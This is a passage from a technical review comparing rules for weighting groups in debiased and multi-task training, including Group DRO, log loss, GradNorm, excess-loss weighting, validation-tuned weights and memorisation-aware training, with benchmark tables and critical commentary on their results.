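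The 2024 results fit the later reading in one respect. The loss term lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on GG but only 0.4 on CC, so CC went from the lowest accuracy to the highest. This would be expected if the term moved weight from the other groups to CC. But accuracy on CC did not improve, and the changes are close to the spread between runs.

The experiment may also have been a weak test of boosting low loss. In the earlier worked example, the loss term barely changed CC's weight at the full method's step size, and such a small change is unlikely to cause a two-point fall. Either the losses differed by much more than in that example, or this run used a larger step size, or the fall was mostly chance. A plot of this run's weights would help show which, but neither paper includes one.

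### How the weights move during training

On MultiCelebA, CC gains weight during training under the full method and loses it under Group DRO. The gradient term can also raise CC's weight, and it accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, so this result does not show that low loss raises CC's weight in the full method. The papers also don't compare the method with weights that favour CC on a fixed schedule. If a schedule that raised CC's weight at the same pace gave the same accuracy, the method would not need to measure losses or gradients during training. Anyone with the group labels could run this test with little extra compute, since it requires no separate gradients.

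### The effect of the new groups

The method changes both the groups and the weights, so Kim and colleagues also tested each change separately. The next table compares the usual groups, defined by label and attributes, with their four groups.

| Method | Groups | GG | GC | CG | CC | Unbiased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subsampling | Label and attributes | 77.1 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 78.0 | 77.7 ± 0.6 |
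| Subsampling | Fit with each bias | 78.5 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 67.0 | 73.3 ± 1.7 |
| Group DRO | Label and attributes | 81.2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 74.6 | 78.4 ± 0.7 |
| Group DRO | Fit with each bias | 83.1 | 79.5 | 80.7 | 71.8 | 78.8 ± 1.4 |
| Full method | Label and attributes | 79.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 79.2 ± 1.4 |
| Full method | Fit with each bias | 82.4 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.9 ± 0.2 |

The new groups raise the full method's accuracy by 3.7 points, but they hardly change Group DRO's average and they make subsampling worse. Subsampling keeps 600 images with the new groups instead of 320, but 73% of those 600 have high cheekbones. This imbalance may explain its lower score, since the accuracy measure counts both labels equally. When the groups depend on attributes alone, the full method scores 78.6%.

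The strongest evidence against boosting groups with high loss comes from combining this table with the test of weight rules. On the same four groups, CC accuracy was 71.8% with Group DRO and 78.4% with fixed equal weights, while GG accuracy was higher with Group DRO. The 6.6-point difference on CC is several times larger than the uncertainty from three runs, so Group DRO's rule seems to harm CC on this dataset, as Kim and colleagues argue. But this supports using equal weights just as much as it supports boosting groups with low loss.

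Puzzlingly, the scores for the full method with groups defined by label and attributes are almost identical to those for fixed equal weights with the new groups. No group accuracy differs by more than 0.2 points, and the standard deviations match too. In the workshop paper, the same two experiments agree to within 0.1 points in every group. The scores in that paper for the loss term alone and for the full method with groups defined by attributes alone also agree to within 0.2 points.

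Separate experiments whose results vary by a point or more from run to run are unlikely to match this closely. The tables may report the same runs under two descriptions, but neither paper comments on the matches. If the runs are the same, one of the two 3.7-point gains, from the weight rule or from the new groups, has no separate experiment to support it. Either way, the two gains cannot be added, because both end at the same 82.9%.

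### Later studies on the same benchmarks

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 use some of these datasets or closely related ones. None of them runs Kim and colleagues' method or tests whether boosting groups with low loss reduces bias, but they show how much baseline scores can vary between papers.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) looks for a less biased network inside an ordinary one by removing neurons. On Multi-Color MNIST, the ordinary network has an unbiased accuracy of 58.2%, 16 points below the 74.2% that Kim and colleagues report for ERM. The best method in the comparison reaches 73.1%, also below that ERM score. Tuning may explain part of the difference. The workshop paper lists the same ERM score and describes tuning on test data for this dataset, and it does not say that ERM was an exception. The 80.0% for the full method is therefore comparable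 only with other scores in the same table.

Kappiyath and colleagues used CelebA to build another dataset, in which the label is smiling and the spurious attributes are again gender and age. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 37.9%, only 1.9 points above ERM's, although its average loss of accuracy on groups that break a correlation was much smaller (5.8 points, compared with 22.8 for ERM). The low worst-group accuracy gives some support to the view that Group DRO struggles with two biases, but Kappiyath and colleagues did not examine whether memorisation was the cause. Seo and colleagues followed the same protocol and got a worst-group accuracy of 46.9% for ERM, about 11 points higher than the 36.0% that Kappiyath and colleagues reported.

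Sebra, the method that Kappiyath and colleagues propose, gives extra weight to examples with low loss, but does so to find biased examples. It multiplies each example's loss by a power of the probability that the network gives the right label, so training concentrates on examples that the network already classifies well. Sebra removes each example once the network has learned it, and ranks the examples from most to least biased by the order of removal. On UrbanCars, this ranking agreed well with the known groups (rank correlation 0.85). Sebra then uses the ranking to train a second model, which had a worst-group accuracy of 65.3% on the smiling task.

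## Other signals for setting group weights

Training loss alone cannot distinguish a small memorised group from a large easy one, or a group that needs more training from one with noisy labels. Other rules set the weights using quantities such as the gap between a group's loss and the lowest loss it could reach, or the network's performance on held-out data. The table shows which way each rule would move these groups' weights, starting from equal weights.

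| Signal | Small memorised group | Large easy group | Group with noisy labels | Requirements beyond group labels for the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse of training loss | Up | Up | Down | None |
| Gradient length and progress | Up or down | Up or down | Up | A separate gradient for each group |
| Differences between training losses | Down | Down | Up | A separate gradient for each group |
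| Excess training loss | Down | Down | Down | A separate gradient for each group and a record of past ones |
| Validation loss | Up or down | Usually down | Usually down | Held-out data with group labels, and repeated fitting |
| Held-out predictions | Up | Down | Up for mislabelled examples | Two extra networks, but no group labels for the training data |

The excess-loss rule can lower all three because it moves weight to groups that the network has yet to fit.

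### Relative loss

A simple way to boost groups with low loss is to minimise the sum of the logarithms of the group losses. The gradient of $\log L_g$ is $\nabla L_g / L_g$, so

$$\nabla \sum_g \log L_g = \sum_g \frac{1}{L_g}\,\nabla L_g.$$

Each group's weight is therefore one over its current loss. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are

$$w_g = \frac{1/L_g}{\sum_h 1/L_h}.$$

Only relative changes in loss count. Lowering a group's loss from 0.10 to 0.05 improves the objective as much as lowering another's from 2 to 1. Here are the weights for the invented MultiCelebA losses from the worked example of Kim and colleagues' loss term:

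| Group | Training loss | One over the loss | Weight | Weight times loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GG | 0.10 | 10 | 0.256 | 0.026 |
| GC | 0.20 | 5 | 0.128 | 0.026 |
| CG | 0.25 | 4 | 0.103 | 0.026 |
| CC | 0.05 | 20 | 0.513 | 0.026 |

With the same losses, one step of the loss term raised CC's weight only from 0.25 to 0.256, even with a step size of 1. The log loss immediately gives CC a weight of 0.51. It has no weights to learn and needs no separate gradients.

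The linear model of the gender shortcut suggests that this could help. In that example, the network gave the right label a probability of 0.99 on CC and 0.90 on the other groups, and the push towards the shortcut disappeared when CC had a weight of 0.77. The corresponding losses are 0.010 and 0.105, so the log loss gives CC a weight of 0.78. The two weights are close because a group's loss is nearly equal to its average error when losses are small, so dividing by the loss gives every group about the same influence.

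But the rule treats memorised and easy groups the same way. If a memorised group and an easy group both have a loss of 0.05, and a noisy group has a loss of 0.55, the weights are 48%, 48% and 4%. The objective also has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a group's loss falls towards minus infinity as the network gets closer to fitting that group perfectly, however badly it does on the others.

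Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Dual-Balancing for Multi-Task Learning*, studied the log loss for networks that learn several tasks, where it stops tasks with large losses from dominating. They also compared it with IMTL-L, an earlier method that learns a number $s_g$ for each task and minimises

$$\sum_g \left(e^{s_g} L_g - s_g\right).$$

The factor $e^{s_g}$ is the weight, and subtracting $s_g$ keeps the method from shrinking every weight to zero. The derivative with respect to $s_g$ is $e^{s_g} L_g - 1$, which is zero when the weight is $1/L_g$. Substituting this weight gives $1 + \log L_g$, so IMTL-L would be equivalent to minimising $\log L_g$ if it solved for $s_g$ exactly. In practice, it takes one gradient step on $s_g$ per training step, so the weights lag behind the losses.

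The table gives the average percentage change in performance compared with training a separate network for each task, over three runs. It includes GradNorm, which is described next.

| Dataset | Tasks | Equal weights | Log loss | IMTL-L | GradNorm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NYUv2 (indoor scenes) | 3 | −1.78 | +0.06 | −1.92 | −1.24 |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 2 | −2.05 | −0.38 | −2.15 | −1.55 |
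| Office-31 (objects) | 3 | −0.61 | +0.93 | −0.63 | −0.59 |
| Office-Home (objects) | 4 | −0.92 | −0.73 | −1.10 | −0.90 |
| QM9 (molecules) | 11 | −146.3 | −74.4 | −77.1 | −227.5 |

The log loss beats equal weights on every dataset, while IMTL-L does so only on QM9. The two Office datasets most resemble debiased training because their tasks all involve classifying objects in images from different sources. The log loss gains 1.5 points on one and 0.2 on the other, and the second gain is well within the variation between runs. None of these experiments involves a spurious correlation.

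### Gradient length

GradNorm tries to give every task's weighted gradient a similar length. Without its correction for progress, the weights would be

$$w_g = \frac{1/\lVert \nabla L_g \rVert}{\sum_h 1/\lVert \nabla L_h \rVert}.$$

GradNorm's balancing of gradient sizes favours a memorised group, whose gradient is small. However, GradNorm also measures each task's current loss as a fraction of its initial loss, and gives more weight to tasks that have made less progress. A memorised group has made a lot of progress by this measure, so the correction lowers its weight. This may be why, on MultiCelebA, GradNorm nearly matched Kim and colleagues' full method on average but did worse on CC. He and colleagues point out that the correction also handles noisy labels badly, because it treats a loss that stays high as a sign of insufficient training.

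Lin and colleagues simplify the method by dividing each gradient by its length at every step, adding the results, and multiplying the sum by the length of the longest gradient. They argue that if some gradients are long and others short, the network has finished learning some tasks but not others, so it should take a large step away from that point. On NYUv2, scaling by the longest gradient worked better than scaling by the shortest, the mean or the median. Their version addresses the complaint that MGDA almost stops training once one gradient becomes short, but it still requires calculating a gradient for every task at every step.

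Their full method applies this scaling to the gradients of the log losses, and it had the best average result on all five datasets. Adding the logarithm would make less difference for groups that share a whole network. The gradient of $\log L_g$ is $\nabla L_g / L_g$, which has the same direction as $\nabla L_g$, so normalising the gradient cancels the logarithm's effect except on the overall step length and the running averages that the method uses.

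### Whether learned weights beat fixed ones

Methods that learn weights do not always beat a plain sum of losses. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared the plain sum with MGDA, the full version of IMTL and several other methods on three image datasets and on simulated robot tasks. They tuned ordinary regularisation for the image experiments. None of the methods consistently beat the plain sum. On the 40 attributes of CelebA, the 95% confidence intervals largely overlapped, although the slowest method took about 35 times as long as the plain sum. On 50 robot tasks, one run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with MGDA.

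Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods help mainly by acting as regularisation. Without explicit regularisation, training on the plain sum of the losses overfitted CelebA sooner than the specialised methods did, but it reached a similar accuracy if stopped earlier. MGDA ended with a higher training loss than the plain sum, which is consistent with its avoiding any step that harms one task.

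This offers another explanation for MGDA's gain of 3.1 points over equal weights on MultiCelebA. MGDA may have reduced overfitting in general without finding a better balance between the groups. Its large gain on GC, already the most accurate group, fits this explanation. One could test it by tuning the regularisation and stopping point of equal-weight training as thoroughly as those of the full method. But the results for multiple tasks may not carry over to debiased training, where a shortcut that helps one group causes errors in another. The usual implementation of MGDA also rescales each gradient before choosing the weights, so the comparison provides little evidence about MGDA's tendency to favour short gradients.

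More recently, Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2025) disputed the general conclusion in *LDC-MTL*. They report that their method beats fixed weights on Cityscapes, even when those weights are chosen by a search. On the 40 CelebA tasks, it performed 1.31% better on average than separate networks, while equal weights performed 4.15% worse. Training took at most 1.11 times as long as with fixed weights, because the method does not need separate gradients.

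LDC-MTL adds a penalty on the differences between the tasks' losses, after putting the losses on a common scale. In one version, the two updates use

$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \lvert L_i - L_{i+1} \rvert, \qquad g = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i L_i,$$

where $K$ is the number of tasks. Both the network and the weights take steps to lower $f + \lambda g$, with $\lambda$ a fixed constant. The penalty $f$ does not contain the weights, so the weights respond only to $g$ and move towards tasks with low loss, just as in Kim and colleagues' loss term. Any evening out of the losses has to come from the network's own update, which includes the penalty.

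On QM9, the learned weights ended up nearly equal, yet the method's performance drop relative to separate networks was 49.5%, compared with 177.6% when the weights were equal throughout training. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the path of training matters more than the final weights. But their ablation suggests a simpler reason for much of the difference, because putting the losses on a logarithmic scale, without the rest of the method, reduced the drop to 89.6%.

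### Evening out the losses

Phan, Wilson and Lei (2024), in *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness*, also treat the group losses as several objectives, but do so to even out the losses. They reject MGDA because it favours short gradients and gives no control over which group to prioritise.

They first turn the losses into proportions with the softmax function, $p_g = e^{L_g}/\sum_h e^{L_h}$, and look for the direction that raises the entropy of these proportions fastest. Entropy measures how evenly the proportions are spread, so it is highest when all the losses are equal. The direction combines the group gradients, and after simplification the coefficient of group $g$ is

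$$p_g\,\Big(L_g - \sum_h p_h L_h\Big).$$

This has the same form as the slope of Kim and colleagues' loss term, with $p_g$ in place of the group weight. For the losses in the earlier table, the coefficients are −0.013 for GG, 0.011 for GC, 0.026 for CG and −0.024 for CC. All are within 0.002 of the loss term's slopes at equal weights. However, Kim and colleagues raise the weight of a group with a negative value, while a step in this direction would harm such a group to help those with high loss.

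At each step, the method approximates the entropy direction by solving a small optimisation problem. It finds non-negative weights that add up to one and maximise the dot product between the combined gradient and this direction. The step must not raise the loss of the group that currently has the highest loss, and it must not raise any other group's loss faster than the entropy direction would. Once the losses are nearly equal, the method switches to equal weights.

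A memorised group and an easy group would both lose weight at first, and their losses could rise. This would do little harm to the easy group. For the memorised group, a higher training loss could mean that the network is forgetting individual images, which would be harmless, or that it is losing features it needs for new images. Phan and colleagues criticise Group DRO because a few mislabelled examples can keep a group's loss high and shift weight away from the other groups. Their own update direction also favours such a group. The second constraint limits the harm to the other groups at each step, but if noise keeps the losses uneven, the method may never reach the stage of equal weights.

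They trained a ResNet50 on two familiar datasets and took the Group DRO results from earlier papers. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Group DRO, worst group | Evening out losses, worst group | Group DRO, average | Evening out losses, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 86.7 | 91.9 | 93.2 | 90.9 |
| CelebA | 86.3 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 92.7 |

At least one of the Waterbirds figures must be wrong, because average accuracy cannot be lower than accuracy in the worst group. The CelebA result is more convincing, though its lead of 5.1 points would be about half as large if Group DRO's score were the 88.9% that Kim and colleagues report. Their own method scored 91.8% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA. These benchmarks cannot show which way of treating low loss is right, because two methods that treat it in opposite ways get similar results on data with one spurious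 correlation.

The clearest evidence for evening out the losses comes from MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs with misleading surroundings. When Phan and colleagues trained the whole network, worst-group accuracy was 62.8% with equal weights and 76.9% with their method. When they instead froze a larger network and trained only 47,000 added parameters, the two scores were 74.7% and 77.0%, a difference within the variation between runs. Equal weights therefore reduced accuracy much less when the network had few parameters to train, perhaps because it could memorise less.

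A user can also set the balance by multiplying each group's loss by a chosen constant. With equal constants, accuracy on new images after one pass through CelebA was between 91.7% and 93.4% in every group. Doubling the constant for blond men, the smallest group, raised their accuracy from 91.7% to 95.6% and lowered accuracy on non-blond men from 93.4% to 91.1%. However, a network has had little opportunity to memorise its training images after a single pass.

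### Excess loss

Excess loss is a group's loss minus the lowest loss that any model could achieve:

$$E_g(\theta) = L_g(\theta) - L_g^*.$$

Suppose that label noise keeps the noisy group's loss from falling below 0.50. Its loss of 0.55 then includes an excess of only 0.05, whereas a clean group that the network has yet to fit has a loss of 1.10, all of it excess. He and colleagues use Group DRO's update but multiply each weight by $e^{\eta E_g}$ instead of $e^{\eta L_g}$. If both excesses stayed constant for ten updates with a step size of 0.1, the clean group would end up with 2.9 times the noisy group's weight. With raw losses, the ratio would be 1.7.

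The lowest possible loss is unknown, so they estimate the excess from the gradient. With one parameter and a bowl-shaped loss $L = L^* + \frac{1}{2}h(\theta - \theta^*)^2$, the gradient is $h(\theta - \theta^*)$. Squaring it and dividing by $2h$ gives exactly $L - L^*$. For a network with gradient $v_g$ and a matrix of second derivatives $H_g$, the corresponding estimate is

$$E_g \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v_g^\top H_g^{-1} v_g.$$

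The full matrix is too large to compute, so He et al. replace it with one number per parameter, the square root of the sum of its squared gradients so far. They also drop the factor of one half. If a parameter's gradient has had size $a$ for $t$ steps, the parameter contributes $a^2/(a\sqrt{t})$, or $a/\sqrt{t}$, to the estimate. Groups with larger gradients therefore get a larger estimated excess and more weight, whereas MGDA gives more weight to groups with smaller gradients.

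This explains why the rule handles noise well, since a noisy task's gradient is often short even when its loss is high. On Office-Home, He and colleagues randomised a growing share of the labels in one of the four tasks. When all of them were random, their method largely preserved accuracy on the three clean tasks, while every other method that learned weights failed. Equal weights were almost as robust in their experiment with two handwritten digits, but not on Office-Home.

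The rule does not help with memorisation, though. A memorised group's training loss and gradient are both close to zero, so its estimated excess is close to zero and it loses weight just as an easy group does. Its excess on new data would be large, but the method does not measure that. The method also has to store one running total per parameter for every group and compute a separate gradient for each group at every step.

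Held-out data can reveal memorisation, but the rule for choosing weights still matters. He and colleagues also tested a method that chooses weights with MGDA on clean validation data. They set aside 20% of the Office-Home training images and added noise only to the rest. With little noise, the method did worse than ordinary MGDA because the validation set was smaller. With a lot of noise, it did slightly better but still lost much of its accuracy. The method used clean labels only to set the weights, so the network still learned from noisy ones.

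### Weights tuned on validation loss

A more direct approach is to choose the weights that give the lowest validation loss after training. This is a bilevel problem, in which an inner optimisation fits the model for given weights and an outer one adjusts the weights:

$$\min_w L_{\text{val}}\big(\hat\theta(w)\big), \qquad \hat\theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_g w_g L_g(\theta).$$

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) argue in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-Population Shifts* that the usual weights are too high for small groups. Weighting the groups equally matches test data in which all groups are equally common, but it makes the model depend heavily on a few examples and learn their peculiarities.

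They work this out for a linear regression with two groups that differ only by a constant, $a_0$ or $a_1$. Let $s$ be the small group's share of the training data, $r$ its share of the test data, $n$ the number of training examples, $d$ the number of features and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. For large $n$, the best weight for the small group is approximately

$$w^* = \frac{r + \kappa s}{1 + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2 (d+1)}{n\,(a_1 - a_0)^2\, s(1-s)}.$$

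With unlimited data, $\kappa$ is zero and the best weight is the group's share of the test data. With less data, the best weight moves towards its share of the training data, which is the weight under ERM. Take $s = 0.05$, $r = 0.5$, 50 features, and a noise variance and a difference between the constants that are both 1:

| Training examples | Examples in the small group | Best weight for the small group |
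| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 0.49 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.27 |

Kim and colleagues recommend giving a small group more weight when the model overfits it, whereas in this regression such a group should get less than an equal share. The regression has no shortcut that a small group could help to correct, so the formula does not show that CC's weight should be lower on MultiCelebA, only that overfitting alone is no reason to raise a group's weight.

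To find good weights for a real classifier, Holstege and colleagues calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the validation loss. At the fitted parameters, the weighted gradients of the training losses add up to zero. If the weight of group $k$ rises slightly, the parameters must move to restore this balance, which gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial w_k} = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L_k,$$

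where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the weighted training loss. The algorithm raises the weights that would lower the validation loss, rescales all the weights, refits the model and repeats. Finally, it keeps the weights with the lowest validation loss.

If a memorised group still has a sizeable gradient, the formula shows whether extra weight would help on new data. If the model has fitted the group so completely that its gradient is almost zero, the derivative is usually almost zero too, even when the group's validation loss is high.

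Holstege and colleagues applied the algorithm to five existing methods, including Group DRO and equal weights, on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They retrained only the last layer of each network. Tuning the weights produced a statistically significant improvement at the 10% level in 12 of the 15 cases, and at the 5% level in 8. Only five gains exceeded one percentage point, and the largest was 5.6 points. The standard weights had an advantage, because the settings were tuned for them and then reused with the tuned weights.

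The gains were largest on Waterbirds, which has the least data. In repeats of the test for equal weights on parts of CelebA, the benefit was greatest with about 10% of the data and smaller at 5%, probably because the validation set had become too small. This would be a serious limitation for a group like CC, which has only 150 images to divide between training and validation. For whole networks, repeated fitting and inverting $H$ would also require a lot of computation.

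*AutoBalance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) approximates the inverse, which makes the approach practical for whole networks. Besides the weights, it tunes the constant shifts and multipliers from the vector-scaling loss. The multipliers can keep influencing a group after the network has fitted it. After a warm-up on part of the data, the algorithm alternates between updating the network on training batches and updating the loss on validation batches. It then trains a new network on all the data with the loss it has found. The whole procedure takes four to five times as long as ordinary training.

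The next table gives test errors in per cent on Waterbirds, with image features from a fixed network. The last column is the sum, over the two types of bird, of the difference in error between the two backgrounds.

| Training loss | Average over groups | Worst group | Difference between backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 23.4 | 43.3 | 33.8 |
| Equal group weights | 20.8 | 36.7 | 20.3 |
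| Group DRO | 16.5 | 32.7 | 6.9 |
| AutoBalance | 15.1 | 30.3 | 4.3 |

AutoBalance has the lowest error on all three measures, though its lead over Group DRO is modest and the paper gives no spread for these results. Tuning on validation data did not always find the best loss. On a version of the image dataset CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes, the best version that tuned only the loss had an error of 21.2%, compared with 20.7% for multipliers set by a formula. Li and colleagues warn that the method can be fragile when some classes have very few examples. For datasets with many classes, they reduce the risk of overfitting the validation set by giving classes of similar size the same settings.

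### Held-out predictions for each example

Bayat and colleagues use held-out predictions for individual training examples in memorisation-aware training (MAT). They train two networks on random halves of the training data, in a way that encourages both to rely on shortcuts. Each network then makes predictions for the half it did not train on. A correction step adjusts these predictions for how often they are right for each label.

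MAT then trains a new network, adding the logarithms of the corrected probabilities to its logits during training. With two labels, if the network has a margin of $m$ on an example and the held-out probability of the right label is $r$, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\left(m + \log\frac{r}{1-r}\right)}\right).$$

Suppose that the new network gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on two images, so both have a margin of 4.6. The first is a memorised CC image with $r = 0.1$, because the held-out network followed the shortcuts. Its shift of −2.2 reduces the probability used in the loss to 0.917 and raises the error from 0.01 to 0.083. The second is an easy GG image with $r = 0.9$. Its shift is +2.2, and its error falls to 0.0011. The CC image now has about 74 times as much influence as the GG image, although the network fits both equally well.

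The shift is a constant, so it loses its influence if the margins keep growing, as ordinary weights do. Bayat and colleagues limit this problem by stopping training according to worst-group accuracy on validation data. Noisy labels are a harder problem. A mislabelled image's label also contradicts the held-out prediction, so MAT gives the image more influence, as it does with images that break a spurious correlation. The correction step works on whole classes and cannot identify individual mistakes.

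The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The method in the last row uses the mistakes of the same kind of held-out networks to divide the data into groups, then applies Group DRO.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| MAT | Validation only | 88.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
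| MAT | None | 88.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 | 68.1 |
| Group DRO with inferred groups | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 |

With group labels only in the validation data, MAT at least matches Group DRO on all four datasets, though some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. In networks trained on Waterbirds, it also reduced self-influence, the measure of memorisation described earlier, and made it more even between the majority and minority groups. Without any group labels, MAT remains close to Group DRO on three datasets but loses 5.9 points on CivilComments. Group DRO with inferred groups does 4.1 points better than MAT on CivilComments and is within a point of it on the other three datasets, so much of MAT's benefit may come from the held-out predictions rather than from how it uses them.
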